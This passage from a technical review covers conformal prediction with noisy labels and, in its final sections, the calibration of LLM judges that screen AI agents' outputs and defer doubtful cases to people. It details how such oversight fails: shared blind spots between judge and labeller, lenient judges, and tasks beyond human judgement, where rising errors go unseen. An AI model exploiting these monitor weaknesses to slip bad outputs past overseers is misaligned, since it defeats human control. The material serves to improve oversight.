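where f(x) is the model's prediction and u(x) its own estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. A threshold of q then gives the interval f(x) ± q × u(x). The CQR score, for "conformalized quantile regression", starts from a lower and an upper limit that the model predicts, and measures how far the outcome lies outside them. Calibration moves both limits by the same amount.

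Suppose the recorded outcome is the true one plus an error Z. According to Proposition 1 of Einbinder and colleagues, clean coverage is at least 1 − α if three conditions hold at every input:

- The error is independent of the true outcome, and equally likely to be positive or negative at any given size.
- The distribution of the true outcome is symmetric and has a single peak.
- The interval contains the median of the true outcome.

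The proof compares outcomes just inside an interval's end with those just outside it. Suppose the upper end is 50 and an instrument reads 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. Half of the true outcomes between 48 and 50 give readings above 50, and half of those between 50 and 52 give readings below it. If 8% of outcomes lie between 48 and 50 and 4% lie between 50 and 52, the noise moves 4% out of the interval and only 2% in. When the distribution of outcomes has a single peak inside the interval, outcomes just inside an end are at least as common as those just outside, so the interval contains the true outcome at least as often as it contains the reading.

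Measurement error can make prediction intervals much wider than necessary. If the true outcome and the error are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an ideal 90% interval for the noisy reading is 41% wider than one for the true outcome, and it contains the true outcome 98% of the time. If the error's standard deviation is half the outcome's, the interval is 12% wider and contains the true outcome 93% of the time.

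The size of the error is allowed to depend on the input, because the argument compares the two sides at each input separately. For example, a thermometer could be far less accurate on cold days. Symmetry rules out the one-sided errors that make input-dependent noise hard to handle with class labels.

The outcome's distribution doesn't have to be symmetric. Theorem A.1 requires only that outcomes just beyond each end of the interval be no more likely than outcomes the same distance inside it, a condition also used in uncertain imputation. The paper states this theorem for any noise with a mean of zero, but the proof needs symmetric noise. For example, suppose the true outcomes are spread evenly between 1 and 3, the interval runs from 0 to 2, and an instrument reads 1 too low 90% of the time and 9 too high 10% of the time. The average error is zero and the interval meets the condition at both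 ends, but it contains 90% of the readings and only 50% of the true outcomes.

Einbinder and colleagues also tested real human ratings, using photographs that about 200 people had rated for beauty on a scale from 1 to 10. They treated the average of all the ratings as the true outcome and the average of ten randomly chosen ratings as the noisy outcome. They trained neural networks on 34,000 photographs with noisy averages, calibrated them on 7,778 more, and measured coverage of the true averages on another 7,778. With clean calibration, the intervals from both kinds of score had 90% coverage. With noisy calibration, the intervals were wider and coverage was above 90%. Choosing the ten ratings at random guarantees that their errors average out to zero, so the test can't show what happens when all the raters share a bias.

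In simulations with 2,000 calibration examples, intervals were also too wide under symmetric noise with frequent extreme errors and under one type of asymmetric noise with a mean of zero. Proposition 1 doesn't cover asymmetric noise, and the counterexample above shows that such noise isn't always safe.

### Errors that make the intervals miss

The same simulations included "contractive" noise, which moved each outcome towards the overall average by a random amount, up to half the distance. Coverage fell below the 90% target. Raters who avoid the ends of a scale would produce such errors. For example, suppose a normally distributed outcome is unrelated to the input, and every recorded value is a quarter of the way from the true value to the average. The 90% interval is then a quarter too narrow and contains the true outcome only 78% of the time.

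Noise that always pushed the outcome upwards lowered coverage when the researchers trained the model on the biased data, but not when they trained it on clean data.

| Model trained on | Predictions | Interval at a 90% target | Coverage of the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scale's readings | 2 kg too high | ± 3.3 kg | 74% |
| Correct weights | right on average | ± 4.6 kg | 98% |

The first model has learned the scale's bias, so its predictions are close to the readings and calibration does not reveal the bias. The second model's predictions differ from the readings, which raises the threshold. As with class labels, errors in the calibration data are most dangerous when the model makes the same errors.

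Even symmetric noise can lower coverage if the outcome has two peaks. Suppose the model predicts 0, and the true outcome is 0 with probability 85% and 10 with probability 15%. The instrument reads 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The readings are 2 away from the prediction in 85% of cases, 8 away in 7.5% and 12 away in 7.5%. The threshold for a 90% target is 8, so the interval runs from −8 to 8. It contains 92.5% of the readings but only 85% of the true outcomes, because half of the outcomes at 10 are read as 8. Einbinder and colleagues built a two-peaked dataset to produce this failure, and coverage did fall below the target.

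If the noise is symmetric, the intervals miss true outcomes at most twice as often as they miss noisy readings. This is because when the true outcome lies above the interval, the reading does too at least half of the time, and the same holds below it. The two-peaked example reaches this limit, with intervals that miss 15% of true outcomes and 7.5% of readings. A developer who knows only that the noise is symmetric can therefore aim for 95% coverage of readings and be sure of at least 90% coverage of true outcomes.

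No comparable result holds when the noise depends on the model's mistakes. In another simulation, Einbinder and colleagues changed 7% of the calibration outcomes by swapping values outside the model's predicted intervals with values inside them. Coverage fell to about 83%, the lowest the disagreement bound allows.

### Limits based on the noise variance

If the developer knows the variance of the noise, Propositions 6 and 7 of Einbinder and colleagues limit the miss rate without assuming that either the noise or the outcome is symmetric. The noise must be independent of the true outcome and have a mean of zero. The argument replaces the abrupt change from hit to miss with a smooth loss that grows with the outcome's distance from the centre of the interval. Mean-zero noise moves an outcome up as much as down on average, so it can't change the average of a loss that is a straight line. It changes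 the average of a curved loss by at most half the largest curvature times the variance. This gives

miss rate for true outcomes ≤ [average smooth loss on noisy outcomes + ½ × c × Var(Z)] / h,

where c is the strongest downward curvature of the loss, averaged over inputs, and h is the value of the loss at the ends of the interval. The developer can compute everything on the right from noisy data and the known variance. If the average loss is 0.05, the curvature term 0.01 and h is 0.5, for example, the intervals miss at most 12% of true outcomes.

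In tests on the two-peaked data and two real datasets, the bound on the smooth loss was close to the measured values. Dividing this bound by h gives a bound on actual misses, but a much looser one, as the paper acknowledges. A convex loss, such as squared error, doesn't need the correction, because noise can only raise its average.

### Correcting the threshold for numerical outcomes

*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* goes further and estimates the threshold that clean data would give. It assumes that the errors have a known distribution, such as a normal one, which depends on neither the input nor the true outcome. The method resembles the class-dependent correction of Sesia and colleagues. Patients with a recorded age of 50 are a mixture of patients whose true ages are near 50, so any statistic computed for each recorded age is a blurred version of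 the same statistic for each true age. The method reverses the blur, a calculation known as deconvolution:

1. Start from the threshold that noisy calibration gives.
2. Lower it slightly. For every pair of ages, measure how often the intervals of patients recorded at one age contain the other.
3. Deconvolve these shares to estimate the same figures for patients' true ages.
4. Estimate clean coverage from how often the intervals contain patients' own true ages.
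5. Repeat until estimated coverage drops below the target, then go back one step.

The researchers tested the method with a 90% coverage target on two sets of medical images, using a model that predicts a person's age from an image. They added normally distributed errors to the calibration ages, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the ages. Interval lengths below are in standard deviations of age.

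| Images | Calibration | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Clean | 90.0% | 0.58 |
| Chest | Noisy | 96.1% | 0.95 |
| Chest | Corrected | 90.6% | 0.67 |
| Hand | Clean | 90.1% | 0.66 |
| Hand | Noisy | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Hand | Corrected | 90.1% | 0.74 |

The corrected intervals may be closer in length to the clean-label intervals than the table suggests. For the hand images, the threshold was 2.42 with the correction and 2.40 with clean labels. Interval length is proportional to the threshold when the model is the same, so the corrected intervals should be about 1% longer, not 12% as in the table.

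A moderate error in the assumed noise level did little harm. Coverage of the chest images fell to 88.5% when the method assumed noise a quarter stronger than it was. If the noise level is unknown, the developer can estimate it using a model trained on noisy ages that also predicts a variance for each image. For very easy images, almost all of that variance must come from the noise, so *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* averages the lowest 1% of predicted variances. For true noise levels of 0.2 and 0.3, this gave estimates of 0.205 and 0.314, and coverage of 90.0% and 90.5%. If even the easiest images were ambiguous, the estimate would be too high and the intervals too short.

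The method has no finite-sample guarantee. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) provides one for outcomes of any shape, including when errors are biased or contractive, if the developer knows how probable each reading is for each true value. Its method first calibrates a set for the noisy reading, with a miss rate γ (gamma) lower than α. It then keeps every possible true value whose reading would fall outside this set with probability at most γ/α.

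With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, for example, the method keeps the values whose readings would fall inside the set at least half of the time. If it drops the true value, the reading has more than a 50% chance of falling outside the set. Readings fall outside at most 5% of the time overall, so the method can drop the true value at most 10% of the time. In simulations, Zheng and colleagues compared this method with calibrating on a single best guess of the true value for each reading. Calibrating on the guesses could give coverage far below 90%, while the new method's coverage stayed at or above 90%.

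### Data streams

When data arrive one at a time and may change, a fixed threshold can become outdated. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) updates the threshold after every example. A common version uses a step size of 0.05 and a 90% coverage target, so the threshold rises by 0.045 when the set misses the label and falls by 0.005 when the set contains it. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold stays level only if the sets miss one label in ten. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) restates the standard guarantee. With these settings and scores between 0 and 1, the miss rate over 10,000 examples stays within about 0.2 percentage points of 10% for any sequence of data.

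With noisy labels, this guarantee applies to the recorded label. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* shows that when labels are flipped at random, the long-run excess in clean coverage follows the same equation as in ordinary calibration. Einbinder and colleagues show more generally that noise is safe in a stream if it is safe at every input and every time step.

To remove the excess, the developer can correct each update. ACI's steps follow the slope of a penalty function called the pinball loss, and *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* replaces it with a "robust pinball loss" for random flips at a known rate. In effect, the new loss replaces each hit (1) or miss (0) with

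(hit or miss − ε × share of all labels in the set) / (1 − ε).

On average, the corrected value equals the hit rate for the true label. With 100 classes, ε = 0.1 and a set of five labels, a hit counts as 1.106 and a miss as −0.006. A hit then lowers the threshold about twice as far as it would without the correction, while a miss raises it by almost the same amount. The paper proves that the difference between coverage and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of examples.

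The next table shows results, averaged over four scores, for a standard image classifier with a 90% target and step sizes that shrink over time.

| Images | ε | Coverage gap, standard loss | Coverage gap, robust loss | Set size, standard loss | Set size, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.05 | 4.1 points | 0.2 points | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 8.4 points | 0.2 points | 29.4 | 4.1 |
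| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.05 | 4.5 points | 0.1 points | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 8.4 points | 0.2 points | 171.2 | 13.1 |

The last row probably understates the harm from ignoring the noise. By the earlier limit of 1 − α/ε, the sets must eventually contain at least a third of all labels on average, or 333 on ImageNet. The average was only 171, so the threshold must have been still rising for much of the test. The researchers flipped the labels themselves, so these results provide little evidence about human errors.

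Some systems never receive the label, only a report of whether the prediction set contained it. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone study what happens when some of these reports are false. If each report has a 5% chance of being wrong, most of the false reports turn hits into misses, because hits are much more common. The reported miss rate then settles at 10% when the true rate is only 5.6%. If reports are wrong at least 10% of the time, even sets that contain every label appear to miss too often, and the threshold keeps rising. In a test on CIFAR-100, coverage approached 100% and the sets grew to include almost all 100 labels.

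Wang and colleagues propose two remedies that don't require a known error rate. One ignores reports that must be false, such as a miss when the set contained every label. This stops the threshold from rising forever, but coverage remains too high. The other also measures the error rate by deliberately returning sets that contain every label or none, since the correct report is then known. In the CIFAR-100 test, 50 such rounds out of 10,000 were enough to keep coverage close to 90%. But an empty set may be unacceptable in a hospital. Most of these rounds also use full sets, which can only be used to measure how often the system reports a hit as a miss.

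Overlooking misses is more dangerous than reporting false ones. If a reviewer overlooks half of the misses and reports no false ones, a true miss rate of 20% is reported as 10%. Coverage is then only 80%, and the problem can't be detected from the reports.

### Missed labels and other losses

Conformal risk control replaces the miss rate with the average of any loss that can't increase as the prediction set grows. It picks the smallest sets whose average loss on the calibration data, plus a small allowance for sample size, is at most α. The expected loss on a new example is then also at most α.

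One such loss is the share of relevant labels that the set leaves out. If a photograph shows a dog, a ball and a bench, and the set contains only "dog" and "ball", the loss is one-third. Proposition 4 of Einbinder and colleagues guarantees that noisy calibration keeps the average loss on the true labels at or below α, under these conditions:

- The input fully determines the true labels.
- Annotators wrongly add or omit each label with probability below one half. These errors may depend on the input and on each other.
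- For a given input, the number of recorded labels is always the same.
- The set contains the labels that annotators are most likely to record.

The condition on the number of labels is hard to meet, because an annotator who overlooks an object usually records one fewer label. Omissions can also hide the model's mistakes. If both the annotator and the model overlook the bench, the recorded loss is zero instead of one-third. Labels that annotators wrongly add are counted as mistakes by the model when the set doesn't contain them.

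The test by Einbinder and colleagues, in which nine annotators labelled 117 photographs and most errors were omissions, is therefore a useful check. The photographs came from COCO, a collection with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained a model on 100,000 images with the original labels, which they treated as true. They calibrated it on 105 of the newly annotated photographs and used the other 12 to measure the loss on noisy labels. On 40,000 images with the original labels, the average share of missed objects stayed within every limit they tried. But the result depends on the habits of nine people, who each labelled only about 15 photographs.

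Larger tests gave the same result. The researchers calibrated on 2,000 grids of four crowdsourced images, with 25% or 40% of the labels wrong. The share of missed labels stayed within the limit, even though the number of recorded labels could vary. They also calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images, after flipping the labels of 10% of the pixels at random or flipping whole rectangles with a probability of 10%. The model still missed no more of the true polyp pixels than allowed. The test didn't simulate errors at the edges of a polyp, which doctors are more likely to make.

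Risk control can also determine whether a language model answers a question or abstains. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on science questions, randomly flipping the labels that marked calibration answers as correct or incorrect. With 10% of the labels flipped, the share of questions the system answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the rate at which it broke its error limit fell from 0.11 to zero. Random flips make a good model look much worse than it is. If 5% of its answers are wrong, flipping 10% of the labels raises the apparent error rate to 14%. The paper calls the extra caution desirable, but that caution depends on the flips being random. If graders instead missed half of the wrong answers and made no other mistakes, the apparent error rate would be 2.5%, and the system would answer questions it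 should decline.

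## Can noisy judgements calibrate the oversight of AI systems?

Noisy judgements can calibrate a system that checks AI outputs automatically and sends the doubtful ones to a person. If the errors are random, the main drawback is that people review more cases than necessary. But if the labellers make the same mistakes as the automated judge, the system accepts more bad outputs than it was calibrated to allow.

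Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 code changes a day, and a second model, the judge, rates each one acceptable or unacceptable. To calibrate the judge, engineers or a weaker model label a few hundred past changes, and split conformal prediction uses these labels to turn the judge's scores into prediction sets. If a set contains one label, the system merges or blocks the change accordingly. If it contains both labels or neither, a person decides.

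Calibration is attractive because the judge's own probabilities are often wrong. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four large language models (LLMs) choose the better of two answers to questions from MT-Bench, a question set for AI assistants. Among verdicts that the judge gave a probability of at least 90%, 18% to 25% disagreed with the human preference. Calibration uses these probabilities only to rank cases, so they don't have to be accurate.

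### Coverage is not accuracy on the accepted cases

Suppose that prediction sets for 1,000 code changes have 90% coverage, and that 600 of the sets contain one label and 400 contain both. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so all 100 misses are among the 600 single-label sets. The system is therefore wrong on 100 of the 600 cases it decides by itself, or 16.7%.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the general rate for two labels. Apart from a correction for the size of the calibration set, it is

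(miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

An empty set always misses the true label. If 50 of the 1,000 sets were empty and 600 still had one label, only 50 misses would remain among the 600, an error rate of 8.3%.

A coverage guarantee also doesn't limit how many cases people must review. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), prediction sets for the ratings of four LLM judges reached their target coverage on all four criteria. But for fluency and consistency, the average set contained 4.5 to 5.0 labels on a five-point scale, so a person would have had to rate almost every text.

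Selective risk control directly targets the error rate among accepted cases. The developer ranks the calibration cases by the judge's uncertainty and looks for the highest cut-off below which at most, say, 10% of the verdicts are wrong. The system accepts new verdicts below the cut-off and defers the rest.

### How SCOPE sets the cut-off

SCOPE applies selective risk control to a judge that chooses between two answers, A and B. LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so SCOPE queries the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averages the two probabilities for A. For example, probabilities of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second average to 0.65. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average, which is highest at 0.5 and lowest near 0 or 1, so a judge whose preference changes with the order counts as uncertain.

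SCOPE then picks the highest cut-off at which

(number of wrong accepted verdicts) + 1 ≤ α × (number of accepted verdicts).

Here α is the limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts. With α = 0.1, 500 accepted calibration verdicts may include at most 49 wrong ones.

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs of answers from each of three benchmarks, using half of the pairs for calibration. The table shows the results for a 10% limit.

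| Benchmark | Error if the judge decides every case | Error among accepted verdicts | Share of verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22–27% | 9.7–9.9% | 25–54% |
| RewardBench | 12–24% | 9.8–9.9% | 59–98% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20–25% | 9.7–9.9% | 43–58% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares harmful and safe answers, the two smallest judges also stayed within the limit, but SCOPE accepted only 14% and 20% of their verdicts.

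The paper's theorem that average error among accepted verdicts is at most α for any judge is too strong. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time at every level of confidence, no cut-off can bring its error down to 10%. But there is a 28% chance that its ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct, which is enough to satisfy the condition. Whichever cut-off SCOPE then selects, 12% of the new verdicts it accepts will be wrong. The problem arises because SCOPE tries many cut-offs and keeps the highest one that passes. It matters little when uncertainty predicts errors well and the calibration set is large, as in these experiments.

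An earlier method, from *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), avoids this problem by testing cut-offs in a fixed order, using an exact binomial limit on the error rate. With 500 accepted verdicts and 95% confidence, this limit allows 38 errors, while SCOPE allows 49. When a judge's confidence is too low, the system passes the case to a stronger model. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement and decided almost 80% of the cases. In the later comparison by Badshah and colleagues, the method accepted 17% to 23% of MT-Bench verdicts, fewer than SCOPE did. Part of the difference comes from its confidence score, which had only three possible values.

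### What random errors in the labels do

To test the effect of noisy labels, Badshah and colleagues randomly reversed up to 20% of the human preferences in the calibration set and measured errors against the original preferences. The ranges in the table cover all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, with a 10% limit.

| Preferences reversed | True error rate that looks like 10% | Measured error among accepted verdicts | Share of verdicts accepted |
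|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.8–10.0% | 25–98% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 4.6–5.6% | 6–82% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.3–2.2% | 1–20% |
| 15% | none | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| 20% | none | 0–0.4% | 0–0.4% |

The second column follows from a short calculation. If a share ε of the preferences is reversed at random, the judge's apparent error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error rate.

With 5% of labels reversed, an apparent error rate of 10% means a true error rate of 5.6%, which agrees with the measurements. With 20% reversed, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 20% of the time, so no cut-off should pass. The few verdicts accepted in the last two rows got through because of lucky calibration samples.

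A developer who knows ε can correct for it by raising the limit on the apparent error rate. To keep the true rate at 10%, the limit would be 14% for ε = 0.05 and 26% for ε = 0.2.

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, found the same pattern in a filter that removes false claims from image descriptions. The filter asks the model that wrote the description whether each claim is true and keeps the claims with a high enough probability of "yes". When the researchers flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random, the error rate among the remaining claims fell from 5.4% to less than 0.1%, but the share of descriptions with no claims left rose from 25% to 77%.

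Random label flips are the favourable case because they don't depend on the judge's verdict. Most accepted verdicts are right, so a random flip usually makes a right verdict look wrong, which tends to make the threshold stricter. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic bias in the labels could instead make the threshold too permissive. That risk applies to their own labels, which came from GPT models. GPT-5.4 agreed with a human annotator on 86% of the 372 claims checked.

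### How often labellers disagree

People also disagree about AI outputs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators judged whether model responses broke a given rule. Pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time, and people agreed with an LLM judge 86.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the LLM judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.80 between people on 1,994 items.

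If two annotators are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, 11% disagreement means that each is wrong about 6% of the time. In the SCOPE test, 5% random errors reduced the median share of accepted verdicts from 55% to 36%, so ordinary human error could substantially reduce the share accepted even in the favourable case where errors are random. But annotators can also make the same mistakes, so their error rate may be higher than 6%.

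Errors are also more common in disputed cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested models that confirm from surgical video whether the surgeon has reached the "critical view of safety", a check before cutting in gallbladder surgery. With standard calibration, the overall rate of false confirmations was close to the 10% target, but it was 17% to 21% on videos where experts disagreed. Limiting the risk on disputed videos separately solved this, but for one model it reduced the share of genuine cases confirmed in time from 33% to 11%.

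### When the labeller shares the judge's blind spots

With two possible answers, a labeller's mistake has one of two effects. If the judge is right, the mistake makes its verdict look wrong. If the judge is also wrong, the two agree and the mistake hides an error. The apparent error rate is therefore

judge's error rate + labeller's error rate − 2 × (rate at which both are wrong).

Calibration becomes too lenient when the judge is also wrong on more than half of the accepted cases that the labeller gets wrong.

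The errors of AI models can overlap this much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested LLM judges on pairs of answers that had reference labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The next table uses these averages to estimate how accurate one judge would look if another model supplied the labels.

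| Judge and labeller | Judge's true error rate | Apparent rate if mistakes were independent | Apparent rate with the measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier models, RewardBench | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| Two frontier models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% | 41% | 16% |
| Frontier judge, small open model as labeller, RewardBench | 11% | 38% | 35% |

In the first two rows, the shared mistakes make the judge look better than it is. The effect is largest on the safety dataset, although wrong reference labels may explain some of it, because they make both models look wrong at once. The weaker labeller in the last row shares few of the judge's mistakes but makes so many of its own that a 10% limit would reject nearly every verdict. Weak labels like these are fairly safe, but they need a correction to be useful.

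Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten judgements from five small open models, each prompted in two ways, contained about as much information as 3.5 independent judgements. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of model, built for making decisions. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

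Some judges also err mostly in one direction. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which LLM judges rejected fewer than a quarter of bad outputs. If such a judge never rejected a good output, a true failure rate of 20% would appear to be below 5%. The prompt can cause this bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of "yes" verdicts among the examples shown to a judge that graded answers about videos. Too many "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points, while too many "no" examples left the judge's verdicts close to human consensus.

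### Measuring the judge's errors

A small set of reliable human labels can reveal these errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. The paper therefore recommends checking each pairing of model and judge against true answers.

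Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such labels to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They measure how often the judge flags bad outputs (the true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). If the limit on true failures is α, the corresponding limit on flagged outputs is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

For example, if a judge flags 80% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, it will flag 12.5% of all outputs when the failure rate is 10%. The formula uses only average rates, so it still holds if the judge's errors depend on the input or are more common where the model also tends to fail. But the human-labelled outputs must come from the same population as the ones the judge labels.

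The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error. Suppose people label 500 outputs, 50 of them bad, and the judge labels another 10,000. At 95% confidence, the limit on flagged outputs falls from 12.5% to about 10.6%, so the model would pass only if its true failure rate were about 7.5% or lower. A test on the 500 human labels alone would pass a model with an observed failure rate of up to 7.8%, so this judge adds nothing. With a judge that flags 95% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones, the model would pass with a true failure rate of up to 8.9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of a small human sample by limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to 30% compared with the best alternative.

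### Judges with search, shortlists and automatic labels

Selective risk control also works for judges that check facts or choose among many answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an uncertain judge search the web and try again before it defers to a person. Their guarantee holds for a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, so they also report a stricter version that accounts for choosing the pair from many candidates. Some of their reference labels came from another language model, and for those the guarantee covers agreement with that model's labels.

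When a judge has to pick the best of 20 answers, its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α. A second cut-off then keeps the error rate of picking one answer from the shortlist at or below ε. With α and ε both set at 10%, the final choice matches the human favourite at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable on the cases the second cut-off accepts as it is on average.

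*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) controls the error rate among labels that a model assigns automatically. It uses a small labelled calibration set to compute a conformal p-value for each label. It then accepts the labels that pass a test designed for many simultaneous decisions. Developers could use it to produce calibration labels for another system, but mistakes in the small labelled set would carry over to the new labels.

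### Tasks that people cannot judge

Calibration on tasks that people can judge doesn't carry over to tasks they can't. Engineers may be able to label 50-line code changes reliably, but not a 10,000-line change written by a system more skilled than they are. The rank argument requires calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, and these are not. Weighting the calibration cases doesn't help either, because none of them resemble the new cases.

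A cut-off calibrated on one task can fail on another, even when people can judge both. When Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's cut-off on RewardBench, where the judges are more accurate, and applied it to the other two benchmarks, 15% to 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, despite the 10% limit. In the opposite direction, only 3.5% to 6.7% were wrong. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a cut-off set on easy science questions gave an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. Even a new prompt that asked the model to reason before answering raised the error rate from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%.

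The researchers could measure these failures because they had correct answers for the hard questions. If nobody could judge the outputs, nobody would see the error rate rise. People could still label them, but they would tend to approve work that looks right, and an AI judge may make the same mistake. Deferring to a person wouldn't solve the problem, because that person couldn't judge the output any better.

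### Using calibrated deferral as a safeguard

Despite these limits, calibrated deferral is better than trusting the judge's stated confidence, and it requires few labels. In the SCOPE experiments, calibrating with 200 labels instead of 1,000 reduced the share of accepted verdicts by at most six percentage points. If the labelling errors are random, the threshold tends to defer more often than necessary, and by the ranking argument the same holds for some errors whose rates vary between inputs.

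The safeguard also depends on the people who review the deferred cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested an automated guard on 125 actions by AI agents, many of them ambiguous or adversarial. To miss no dangerous action, the guard also had to send almost all the safe ones to a person. Because reviewers get tired, the safest policy in the study's model escalated fewer cases than the maximum. Three simulated reviewers also agreed only moderately on which actions were safe, with a kappa of 0.52.

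Showing reviewers the prediction sets may not improve their decisions either. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites a warning by Hullman and colleagues that prediction sets don't automatically lead to better decisions. However, it also cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size.

A developer who uses this safeguard should therefore limit the error rate among accepted cases instead of relying on coverage, and defer as many cases to reviewers as they can handle. The calibration labels should come from people who haven't seen the judge's verdict. Clean audits of randomly chosen accepted cases can reveal mistakes that the judge and the labellers share, if the auditors have more time than the labellers did or better evidence, such as test results. The developer should recalibrate whenever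 the model, the prompt or the mix of tasks changes. The system shouldn't automatically accept verdicts on kinds of tasks that were missing from the calibration set.
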